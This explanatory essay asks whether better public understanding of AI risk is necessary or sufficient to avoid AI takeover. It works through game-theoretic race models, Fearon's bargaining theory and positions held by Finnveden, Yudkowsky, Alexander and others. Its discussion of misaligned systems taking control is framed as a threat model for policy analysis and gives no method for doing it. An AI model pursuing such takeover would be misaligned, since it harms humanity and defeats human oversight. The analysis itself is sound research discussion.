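# Why Better Societal Epistemics May Be Neither Necessary nor Sufficient for AI Safety

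## What does the claim say, and what view does it answer?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Part of it deals with the systems people use today. Much of the rest deals with two kinds of system that companies are still trying to build. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence would far exceed them. Alignment is the task of making such a system pursue the goals its developers intend. If alignment fails in a sufficiently capable system, the feared result is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot win back, possibly leading to human extinction.

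Whether advanced AI is safe depends on more than engineering. Companies choose how fast to build and governments choose what to permit, and both act on what they believe. This is why people are interested in societal epistemics, meaning how well a society and its institutions find out what is true, share it and base decisions on it. Many people who work on AI risk think that society would handle advanced AI safely if it understood the danger well enough. The opposing claim is that better societal epistemics may be neither sufficient for AI safety, since well-informed rivals might race anyway, nor necessary, since a small group of experts might make AI safe while everyone else stays confused.

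The argument uses two ideas from game theory. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose the heads of two AI companies each conclude in private that the next model is too dangerous to build. Until they learn that they agree, neither has any reason to expect the other to hold back. In a collective action problem, each party does what is best for itself, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Overfishing is a standard example. Every skipper may know how few fish remain and still go out, because other crews will catch whatever is left. An AI race, in which companies or states compete to build more capable AI first and caution slows them down, may have the same structure.

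### The case for ignorance as the main danger

Lukas Finnveden states the view in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He argues that the vast majority of powerful people do not want AI to take over, but many of them underestimate the risk. He therefore thinks most of the risk comes from "unforced errors", meaning mistakes people make without being pressured into them. If he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about takeover, his probability of takeover would more than halve. (A person is well calibrated when things they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.) He reasons the same way about extinction. Hardly anyone powerful wants it, and he strongly suspects that the majority could stop the few who do from causing it.

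The argument gets its strength from the fact that an AI takeover would ruin the company that caused it along with its competitors. This is unlike a dispute over taxes or trade, where one side's loss is often the other's gain and better information may only show each side more clearly what to fight for. When people share so strong an interest in avoiding an outcome and still head towards it, a mistake is a natural explanation.

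In his notes to the essay, Finnveden names races as another significant reason for worry, at least where the participants see the gap between winning and losing as comparable to the gap between losing and a takeover. He expects a state that saw a significant chance of takeover to stop the race among its own companies. He is less sure about races between states, though fairly optimistic if everyone involved put the chance at 20% or more. He appeals to common knowledge when discussing brinkmanship, saying that countries could find a better way if they all knew, and knew that the others knew, that the path they were on probably ended in doom.

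The halving is one person's estimate, and Finnveden offers no model or data to support it. It is also a conditional estimate, which is easy to misread as the effect of improving beliefs alone. A world whose leaders hold calibrated beliefs about AI probably also has better institutions and more trust, so learning that we live in such a world would be reassuring for several reasons. Improving beliefs while leaving everything else unchanged would probably have a smaller effect.

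Finnveden's own account of why society reasons badly raises a further difficulty. He blames political and self-serving incentives that distort what people believe. If he is right that these incentives cause the ignorance, supplying better facts may not remove the distortion. He replies that people often choose the truth when the choice is clear to them, and that good reasoning makes it easier to recognise better methods of reasoning, so one improvement can lead to others.

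### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean

A condition is necessary if the result cannot occur without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the result. A passport is necessary for most international flights, but it isn't sufficient because a traveller also needs a ticket. A power cut is sufficient to put out a kitchen light, but someone could also use the switch, so the power cut isn't necessary.

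"Not sufficient" means that a society could understand the danger well and still fail to avoid it, and "not necessary" means that AI could turn out safe in a society that never understood the danger. Read literally, both claims are easy to accept, since one possible case is enough to establish each. Finnveden could accept them too, because someone who thought better epistemics would cut the chance of takeover from 30% to 12% would still have plenty to fear, and might still call better epistemics the best investment available. The disagreement is about how much of the risk better knowledge would remove, and how much would remain for other reasons.

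So it matters which version of the claim is meant. The modest version is the one worth testing, since evidence can count for or against it. It holds that knowledge helps but that other factors, such as incentives, mistrust, power and conflicting values, usually decide the outcome. The strong version, that knowledge is irrelevant, is easily refuted, because nobody guards against a danger that no one has noticed, and even experts working in secret have to understand what they are doing.

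Finnveden wants important decisions to rest with people or AI systems whose beliefs are informed and unbiased. By that standard, a dozen engineers who understood the danger and quietly dealt with it would be a success for good epistemics. The "not necessary" claim is therefore substantive only if it refers to the wider society, meaning voters, legislatures, the press and most officials.

### The steps from danger to safety

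There are at least seven steps between a danger and a society that is safe from it, and each can fail even if all the earlier ones succeed.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Someone detects the danger | The signs stay hidden, or nobody looks |
| Decision makers believe it | They hear the warning and discount it |
| Each knows that the others believe it | They keep their fears private, or take each other's statements for a bluff |
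| They want to act | They care more about winning, or about keeping a rival from winning |
| They are able to act | They lack the authority, or someone replaces them |
| They act together | One party carries on and the rest follow |
| The measure works | The pause leaks, or the safety method fails |

The chance of getting through the whole chain is the product of the chances of its seven steps, each assuming that the earlier steps went well. Suppose the first three steps, which concern knowledge, each have a 50% chance, and the other four each have a 90% chance. Perfect knowledge would then raise the chance of success from about 8% to about 66%. If the knowledge steps instead have a 90% chance each and the others 50%, perfect knowledge raises it only from under 5% to about 6%. These figures are invented, but the two sides differ in roughly this way. Finnveden in effect assigns high chances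 to the later steps once people see the danger clearly, while his critics think most failures happen at those steps. The calculation also leaves out that knowledge may change what people want, which would favour Finnveden.

Even in the first three rows, the problem is not always a lack of information. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known writers on AI takeover, argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that the industry's leaders have been selected for not seeing the difficulties. He thinks anyone who could be argued out of such optimism would not be running an AI company. If he is right, the people running these companies are the least likely to respond to new evidence.

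Wanting to act is the first step for which knowledge may not be enough. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, knows the arguments about AI risk. Yet Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He is an imperfect example, because he adds that his company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. So the two disagree partly about rivals and benefits and partly about how hard alignment is. If Amodei is wrong about the difficulty, he is making an unforced error of the kind Finnveden describes.

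A leader who wanted to stop AI development might still be unable to. Yudkowsky writes that if Demis Hassabis decided Google DeepMind had to close, Google would fire and replace him. If Google's founders ended its AI research, the researchers would take jobs elsewhere. By the same reasoning, joint action would fail if it were only partial. Shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, and datacentres that were legal only in Iceland could still produce the system that kills everyone. All of this depends on his premise that a superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone. If the danger were milder, partial restraint would make people somewhat safer, and persuading a single executive would matter more.

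The last step requires a different kind of knowledge. In Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect disaster, the central difficulty is that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", since a failure would leave nobody to try again. He still thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and guesses that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. On this account, the missing knowledge is technical, and the public would still lack it even if they fully understood the danger.

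The chain from detecting a danger to acting on it can be shorter when a small group both detects the danger and builds the system. The public then doesn't need to understand the danger, but the members of the group still have to believe it is real, believe that their colleagues do too, and act together.

### Who holds which position

*AGI Ruin*, often read as the classic statement of pessimism about coordination, mainly argues on that subject that cooperation among the most powerful actors would not be enough. Yudkowsky writes that if they all held back in unison, this "just delays this time limit", because weaker actors would catch up. He says that two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. His one exception is a complete halt to hardware and software progress across the whole Earth. He also thought little of the cooperation that existed,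 and complained that people who openly disdained talk of AGI safety were leading some of the large laboratories.

In the same list, Yudkowsky directly dismisses better societal epistemics. He was looking for something that an AI weak enough to be safe could do to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and he concluded that no such thing exists. One idea he rejected was "improving public epistemology" by having GPT-4, then an unreleased language model, post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. He wrote that this would be "cool", but that Facebook's AI laboratory would still destroy the world six months later. In an earlier exchange, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he named technical difficulties as the main obstacle and said that everybody would still die "even if the social situation were vastly improved". In April 2022 he also wrote that humanity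 was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard", as Jakub Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

Yudkowsky's view of the danger has changed little since then, but his view of the remedy has changed a good deal. In 2016 he told the science journalist John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he could think of no law he could reasonably decree that would delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers. In 2022 he wrote that deciding not to build AGI was no way out because "GPUs are everywhere", referring to the graphics processors on which AI runs. By 2023, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for *TIME*, he was calling for immediate multinational agreements and the tracking of every GPU sold. In April 2026 he proposed a treaty that would gather the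 expensive specialised chips into a limited number of datacentres under international supervision, which assumes that states can find and control the chips that matter. In effect, he now campaigns for the exception he allowed in 2022.

So the later Yudkowsky holds the modest claim. He writes in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that what scientists and public figures have already said about extinction is enough to motivate policy, so he thinks what is missing is enforceable law. But his plan still relies heavily on shared belief. He credits the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons to American and Soviet leaders both expecting a nuclear war to go badly for them, and he wants the great powers to tell every other state plainly how much they fear superintelligence. He also keeps trying to persuade the public. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Nate Soares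 and Duncan Sabien (2026) marked the anniversary of a book on the danger by giving away a thousand copies.

Others have also argued that a few informed people could be enough. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes two broad plans. Plan A is a global pause, which needs mass awareness, educated politicians and technology for checking that everyone complies. Plan C is for a world in which the race continues, and it does not need an informed public. If the leading companies take alignment seriously, they pause together for as long as their lead over the next competitor lasts, spend that time on alignment research, and at the last possible moment release a system they hope is aligned. Alexander calls Plan C dangerous and defends it as a fallback, because he thinks survival is most likely under Plan A. Nikola Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks that in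 many scenarios only a pause or sharp slowdown within six to twelve months would avert catastrophe. He therefore recommends pressing the companies to adopt one without government involvement, alongside lobbying in California.

Alexander argues against SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), the view that people who think their company is building something catastrophic should leave and tell the world. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, defends SURA, while noting that Alexander still supports a global pause and that the practical differences are smaller than they look. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that Plan C amounts in practice to the reasoning of any racer, that we are the good guys and so we should get there first. He also says that anyone who takes short timelines seriously will naturally be bewildered that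 some people sincerely believe AI may soon be able to destroy the world and are building it at full speed. A lack of warning does not explain why those people, at least, are building it.

Some defenders of the public's judgement rely on more than information. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Hélène Landemore (2026) argues that slogans will not slow AI but that a citizens' assembly could, if it represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the AI companies and national governments.

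## Would rivals who all know the danger still race?

Game theory is useful for testing the claim that knowing the danger is not enough to prevent a race, because the players in its simplest models know their options and what every outcome is worth to everyone. If they still race, ignorance can't be the reason.

In these models, a payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. A strategy is dominant if it gives a player a higher payoff than the alternative whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. This makes the outcome stable, but not necessarily good for anyone.

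Suppose two rivals each choose between racing and restraint. In all three games below, the worst outcome for a player is to hold back while the other races. The games differ in how the players rank the other three outcomes.

| Game | Ranking, best to worst | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race alone, both restrain, both race, restrain alone | Both race |
| Stag hunt | Both restrain, race alone, both race, restrain alone | Both restrain, or both race |
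| Deadlock | Race alone, both race, both restrain, restrain alone | Both race |

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone, and neither wants to be left waiting for the stag while the other chases rabbits. In deadlock, both players prefer racing to joint restraint.

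People who think nobody can stop the AI race usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. If they are right, rivals could understand their situation perfectly and race anyway. If the race is a stag hunt instead, rivals who understood the situation and trusted each other could stop. Much of the disagreement over better societal epistemics therefore depends on which game the AI race is.

### Two countries with the same information

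*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND Corporation paper, models a race between two countries that have the same information and the same view of the benefits and risks. They choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, which shifts resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI first. It gains A, and the other gains a smaller amount, B, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is below 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

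If both stay at baseline, each can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting the first from the second shows that a country does better by accelerating alone if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The left-hand side, g, is what a country expects to gain by improving its odds of coming first.

If the other country is accelerating, both will suffer c anyway, so a country that joins in gains g and loses nothing more. Accelerating is therefore always the best response to acceleration. If g exceeds c, it is also the best response to caution, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If g is smaller than c, caution is the best response to caution, and the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

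As an invented example, suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Then g is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table shows one country's payoff for a low and a high value of the shared cost.

| Outcome | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| It is cautious alone | 34 | 14 |

With a cost of 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. They would still race with perfect knowledge, because each would see that racing was in its own interest.

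Suppose both countries had believed the cost was 10 and then learned it was 30. A country that could count on its rival's restraint would no longer want to accelerate, since that would yield 46 instead of 60. Mutual restraint therefore becomes stable, but mutual acceleration remains stable too, because a country that slowed down alone would drop from 30 to 14. Two governments that were already racing could both believe the cost was 30 and keep racing.

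The test compares the danger with g, not with the full value of winning. In the example, first place is worth 80 more than second, but a shared harm of 17 is enough to end the prisoner's dilemma because accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by only 20 percentage points. A government that compared the danger with everything it would lose by coming second would overestimate its reason to race.

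### How much trust restraint requires

The model also implies how confident a country must be that its rival will be cautious for caution to be the better choice, though this calculation is not one of RAND's own results. Let q be the probability that the other country will be cautious. Accelerating brings an expected gain of g whatever the other country does. It causes the loss c only if the other country would have been cautious, since otherwise both suffer c anyway. Caution is therefore the better choice if q × c > g, that is, if q > g/c.

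With a cost of 30, the required probability that the rival will be cautious is 16/30, or about 53%. It is 80% with a cost of 20 and 16% with a cost of 100. With a cost of 10 it would be 160%, which is impossible, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Better knowledge of the danger lowers the required probability, but not to zero.

Both countries have to meet this threshold, and each has to believe that the other does, so common knowledge matters here too. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until there are ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks.

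The bar never disappears because the model assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one. If the extra danger from joining a race exceeded g, caution would be the best reply even to a rival that was racing. If c also exceeded g, caution would be dominant, and knowing the payoffs would be enough to stop both countries. In her *TIME* article *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, Katja Grace (2023) includes the danger added by another racer among the facts that determine what kind of game AI is. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Someone might sprint because he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob, who might sprint anyway, but two people sprinting are more likely to break the ice than one.

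### What if the alternative is not to build at all?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's post from August 2026, gives a more hopeful answer by modelling a different choice, in which each side either builds superintelligence or doesn't. The post responds to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that AI cannot be controlled in the way nuclear weapons have been. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but to those who fear AGI, building it and "firing" it are the same action. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were well above 50%.

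In the post's model, both sides get zero if neither builds. A side that builds alone gets W if it keeps control of its system. If it loses control, both sides get D, the very negative payoff of doom. If the probability of doom is P, the lone builder's expected payoff is (1 − P)W − P|D|, where |D| is the size of the loss. This is negative when P is greater than W/(W + |D|), so above that threshold neither side wants to build if the other won't. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Ash's figure of 50% is right only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good.

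Above the threshold the game is a stag hunt, so the bad equilibrium, in which both sides build, remains. If one side is building, the danger is already there, and the other at least has a chance of winning if it builds too. The post says that a treaty would be feasible only in the game-theoretic sense, and that the hard part would be assuring each side that the other would comply.

The two models have nearly the same structure. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the minimum trust needed for restraint in the post's model is (1 − P)W divided by P|D|, which is again the expected gain from racing divided by the expected harm. With a 20% chance of doom, and doom nine times as bad as winning is good, the required trust is about 44%.

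The models define restraint differently. In RAND's, the cautious countries are still building AGI, and c covers only the extra danger that comes from haste. Suppose AGI had a 40% chance of killing everyone at the baseline pace and a 45% chance at the accelerated one. Then c would reflect only the five-point difference. Someone who thought AGI was about equally deadly at any speed would therefore find a prisoner's dilemma in RAND's model and a stag hunt in the post's. These results are compatible, because a very great danger may give rivals a strong reason to stop but little reason to slow down slightly.

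The two models also treat losing differently. In RAND's model, each country has an even chance of coming second even if both are cautious, so the fear of coming second is a reason to accelerate. In the post's model, nobody loses if nobody builds, so how bad losing is doesn't affect whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The author takes this as an answer to Ash. But a worse loss still makes mutual restraint harder to reach, because each side needs more trust that the other will refrain. Suppose winning is worth 100 and doom −900, with a 20% chance of doom. If losing is worth −100, refraining is the better choice once the other side is at least 44% likely to refrain. If losing is worth −500, the other side must be about 71% likely to refrain.

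Assigning a value of zero to a world without superintelligence is also open to question. A commenter on the post pointed out that a leader who expects to die of old age might see building quickly as a way to live more or less forever. For such a person, a world without superintelligence is a bad outcome. The author replied that government decision makers are not taking this into account, though the heads of AI companies might be.

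### Learning about the prize as well as the danger

So far, better knowledge has meant only learning that the danger is greater. In a 2024 passage quoted in the post, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that if the American and Chinese governments understood AGI well enough to take the safety risk seriously, they would also understand that economic and military predominance was at stake. In RAND's terms, A would rise together with c. If the two countries in the example learned that the shared cost was 30, but also that first place was worth 160 more than second, g would be 32 and they would again face a prisoner's dilemma.

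It is hard to persuade a government that AI could overpower humanity without also persuading it that AI could overpower its enemies. This is a serious problem for the view that ignorance is the main danger.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept Aschenbrenner's premise but draw the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces, then a state that lost control of it would be in mortal danger too. A rival that saw the project nearing completion might attack the datacentres to stop it. Even if the project succeeded, the few people controlling the system would have enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman argue that these dangers grow with the advantage a state could gain, so informed and rational states face a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt.

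In one of their own examples of that dilemma, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers equally bad. A state that cares above all about its survival will then build, knowingly accepting a 10% risk of extinction. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would hold back too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

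Katzke and Futerman think that the dangers of war and of concentrated power make racing so unattractive that a modest amount of trust would be enough to prevent it. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which doesn't match the game they describe. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the other side will also show restraint is greater than one in nine. This threshold is low partly because restraint alone is only slightly worse than a mutual race, yet elsewhere they treat being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. They also suggest that states could establish trust simply by showing each other that they are rational. That does not follow, because in a stag hunt a rational state will race if it expects its rival to race.

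Some governments may not be in a stag hunt because of what they value. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a state that measures its security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. By that measure, the state becomes less secure whenever it slows down alone, so the result is a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone cuts safety to the minimum. This result depends heavily on the measure, which omits any catastrophe that hurts both sides. Still, a government might well think this way if defeat by a rival seemed immediate and losing control of AI seemed remote. More facts about the danger would help only if they changed how much weight the government gave to the future.

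### Is racing really in the racers' interest?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They say that only the order of these numbers matters. They then revise the payoffs in three steps to argue against racing.

1. Racing increases several independent risks, including nuclear war, so they lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1.
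2. The winner may not gain lasting dominance, since rivals could steal its models or sabotage its datacentres, so they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3.
3. Cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would make restraint safer and more rewarding, so they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5.

The result is a stag hunt, but the first two steps are not enough to produce it. After the first, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, so learning that a mutual race is more dangerous than people thought does not by itself give anyone a reason to stop. After the second, racing alone and mutual restraint are equally good, and racing is still at least as good as restraint whatever the rival does. Only the third step makes restraint strictly better against a cautious rival, and it assumes that cooperation can work, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute. However, applying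 the extra risks only to a mutual race is a cautious assumption. A country racing alone could also lose control of its system, and counting that risk would bring the game closer to a stag hunt without any assumption about cooperation.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. They consider the case unrealistic because a country's own choice affects its rival's. By racing, it may convince the rival that restraint is hopeless, and the belief that a race is inevitable can then become self-fulfilling. Writing in July 2025, they thought no real race to AGI had begun, partly because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems. They add that cooperation would be a realistic prospect if the leading nations came to understand the risks of a race. This is close to Finnveden's optimism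 about informed leaders.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes racing from being in a situation that rewards it, so the fact that companies and governments are racing does not show that racing benefits them. Champions who play chess when all the prizes are for checkers are making a mistake, however hard they play. Grace imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

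If Grace is right, the racers misunderstand their own interests, and better knowledge could do a lot of good. But her earlier article gives a reason to doubt that it would be enough. Most people have little stake in whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors who want fame and money may care a lot. So the same race could be a stag hunt for two populations and a prisoner's dilemma for the people who run the companies.

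### When both sides would rather race

In deadlock, neither side wants an agreement. RAND's model produces deadlock only if c is negative, meaning that acceleration does more good than harm, which Abraham and colleagues consider implausible. However, their model leaves out the benefits of getting AGI sooner. Someone who expected AGI to cure diseases and speed up growth, and thought the added danger was small, might well believe that haste was good on balance.

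The post's model produces deadlock when losing is less bad than winning is good and the chance of doom is low. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing −50 and doom −900. If two sides had even odds of winning, both would prefer a race to a world without superintelligence as long as the chance of doom was below about 2.7%. Between 2.7% and 10% they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10% in a stag hunt. Rivals who gradually learned that the danger was greater would therefore move from deadlock to a prisoner's dilemma, where both want an agreement but neither would keep it, and then to a stag hunt, where both would keep it if they trusted each other. The two sides can also be in different games at the same time, since the one that expects to win has less reason to want a pause.

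When danger builds up slowly, players who look only at the current round can mistake a dilemma for deadlock. The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) pays each player 2 in a round when both develop unsafely and only 1 when both develop safely, so neither has a reason to want joint restraint in any single round. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a disaster in which they would lose everything. Joint safety is therefore better once the maximum chance of disaster exceeds about 13%.

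### Repeated play and more players

In real life, countries and companies can revise their choices. If rivals play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with no known end, and care enough about the future, each can hold back for fear that the other will retaliate. If they know which round is the last, both will defect in it because no retaliation can follow. Cooperating in the round before can't change that, so they defect then too, and so on back to the first round.

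AGI complicates this because its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a version in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn smaller returns from AI until it does. If each country commits to one pace throughout, mutual caution can be stable even when g exceeds c, provided that it earns sufficiently higher interim returns than accelerating alone. In the example with a cost of 10, these returns must be higher by about 0.7 per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and by 6 if it has a 50% chance. They may not be higher at all, since a country that pulled ahead would probably earn more in the meantime.

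The threat of retaliation can help too. Each country might promise to stay cautious until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate for good. This works best when AGI is far off and mutual caution leaves both countries better off in the meantime than mutual acceleration would. As AGI gets closer, less time remains to punish a country that breaks its promise, and cooperation again depends on whether c exceeds g, as in the one-shot game. So if countries become aware of the danger only when AGI is close, the threat of retaliation will help least.

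Repeating the game does not always help either. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND analysis, starts with a one-shot game between the United States and China that ends in mutual sabotage. Repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes each make the competition worse. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge once the model includes existential risks that accumulate over time.

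More players generally make restraint harder. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who copy whichever behaviour is doing well. When the prize is close and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the outcome depends on the risk that an unsafe developer suffers a disaster. If that risk is below 33%, unsafe development spreads and is also better for the group. If it is above 78%, safe development spreads. In between, unsafe development spreads even though the group would be better off developing safely. These figures apply to races between two developers. With more developers in each race, the range of risk in which safe development spreads by itself disappears, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them will cut corners and win.

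The same effect appears in the trust calculation. With a shared cost of 30, a country facing one rival needed to be 53% confident that the rival would be cautious. If it faced four rivals who decided independently, any one of whom could impose the shared cost, it would need to be about 85% confident in each, with the rest of the model unchanged.

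## Which kinds of knowledge would change a race?

Rivals in an AI race could know at least four kinds of things: how dangerous the technology is, how capable the other side is, what it intends, and whether it is keeping an agreement. Each kind of knowledge affects a different part of the decision to race, and learning about a rival's capabilities can make a disaster more likely.

| What a racer learns | What this can change | What it leaves open |
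|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the technology is | The expected cost of racing | Whether rivals will hold back too |
| How capable its rivals are | What it gains by cutting corners, which may rise or fall | Whether rivals want to race |
| What its rivals intend | How far it trusts them to hold back | Whether they are lying or will change their minds |
| Whether its rivals are keeping an agreement | Whether cheating pays | Whether it can respond in time |

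Learning that the technology is more dangerous can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but rivals may still race. Learning how to make it safer can also help less than one would hope, because competitors may respond by taking more risks, just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds this effect, called risk compensation, in a model of two competing states. When the states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation can weaken or even reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer.

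### Why rivals with no secrets may still fail to agree

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon separates problems of information from problems of trust. He starts from the fact that fighting brings losses to both sides. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would suffer losses worth 20 by fighting. Each can expect 30 from a war, so both would be better off with any division that gave each of them more than 30. Fearon asks what stops rational leaders from agreeing on one.

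Sometimes the obstacle is private information. Leaders know more about their own forces and resolve than their rivals do, and they have a reason to exaggerate both to get a better deal, so talking alone may not reveal the truth. In other cases the obstacle is a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a particular deal to war, but at least one of them would have an incentive to break it and nobody could enforce it. Fearon treats these as distinct causes, and a commitment problem can lead to war even between states that know everything about each other.

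He gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Dealing with each other repeatedly doesn't help, because someone who has been shot can't retaliate.

A shift in power can have the same effect. Suppose a disputed region yields 1 a year, and both states value each year at 90% of the year before, so that holding the region forever is worth 10. The weakening state has a 70% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance from next year on, and a war would cost it 1. Fighting now is therefore worth 6 to it. If it keeps the peace, the rising state can offer it everything the region yields this year, but from next year will be strong enough to leave it only 0.1 a year, so peace is worth only 1.9. Both states would prefer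 a permanent split that gave the weakening state 65%, but the rising state would abandon that deal next year, so they could go to war even if they agreed on every number in this example.

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It concludes that both problems, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. An agreement to slow AI also faces a commitment problem, which AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls the "assurance dilemma". The article quotes JD Vance, the US vice-president, who was asked in an interview whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks of AI became intolerable. He said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well. The danger was already known in this scenario, but his answer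 still depended partly on what China would do.

Learning what a rival intends could help if the race is a stag hunt. Fearon thinks two states should easily solve such a game by communicating if coordination is really their only problem, but he may be too optimistic. In the previous section's example with a shared loss of 30, even a country that has decided to accelerate does better if its rival is cautious. It would therefore promise restraint whether or not it meant to keep the promise, so its rival would have little reason to believe it.

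### When knowing a rival's strength raises the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that rivals could behave less safely if they knew how far along the others were, though one might expect the opposite. Their model of a race to build the first powerful AI has five steps.

1. Each team starts with a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety.
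3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore runs a 30% risk.
5. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner's AI works, each loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

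The number µ represents how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Complete safety costs a team only one point, so if µ is large, a strong team can usually afford it. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the formulas give these results:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

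A team that knows nothing expects to win half the time. If it starts from complete safety and gives up a little, it becomes slightly more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster in the races it would have won anyway. These effects cancel out, so it has no reason to give up any safety.

A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability. A team with a capability of 0.4 takes very few precautions, because it will probably lose and will suffer from its carelessness only if it wins. Most disasters therefore come from races in which both teams are weak.

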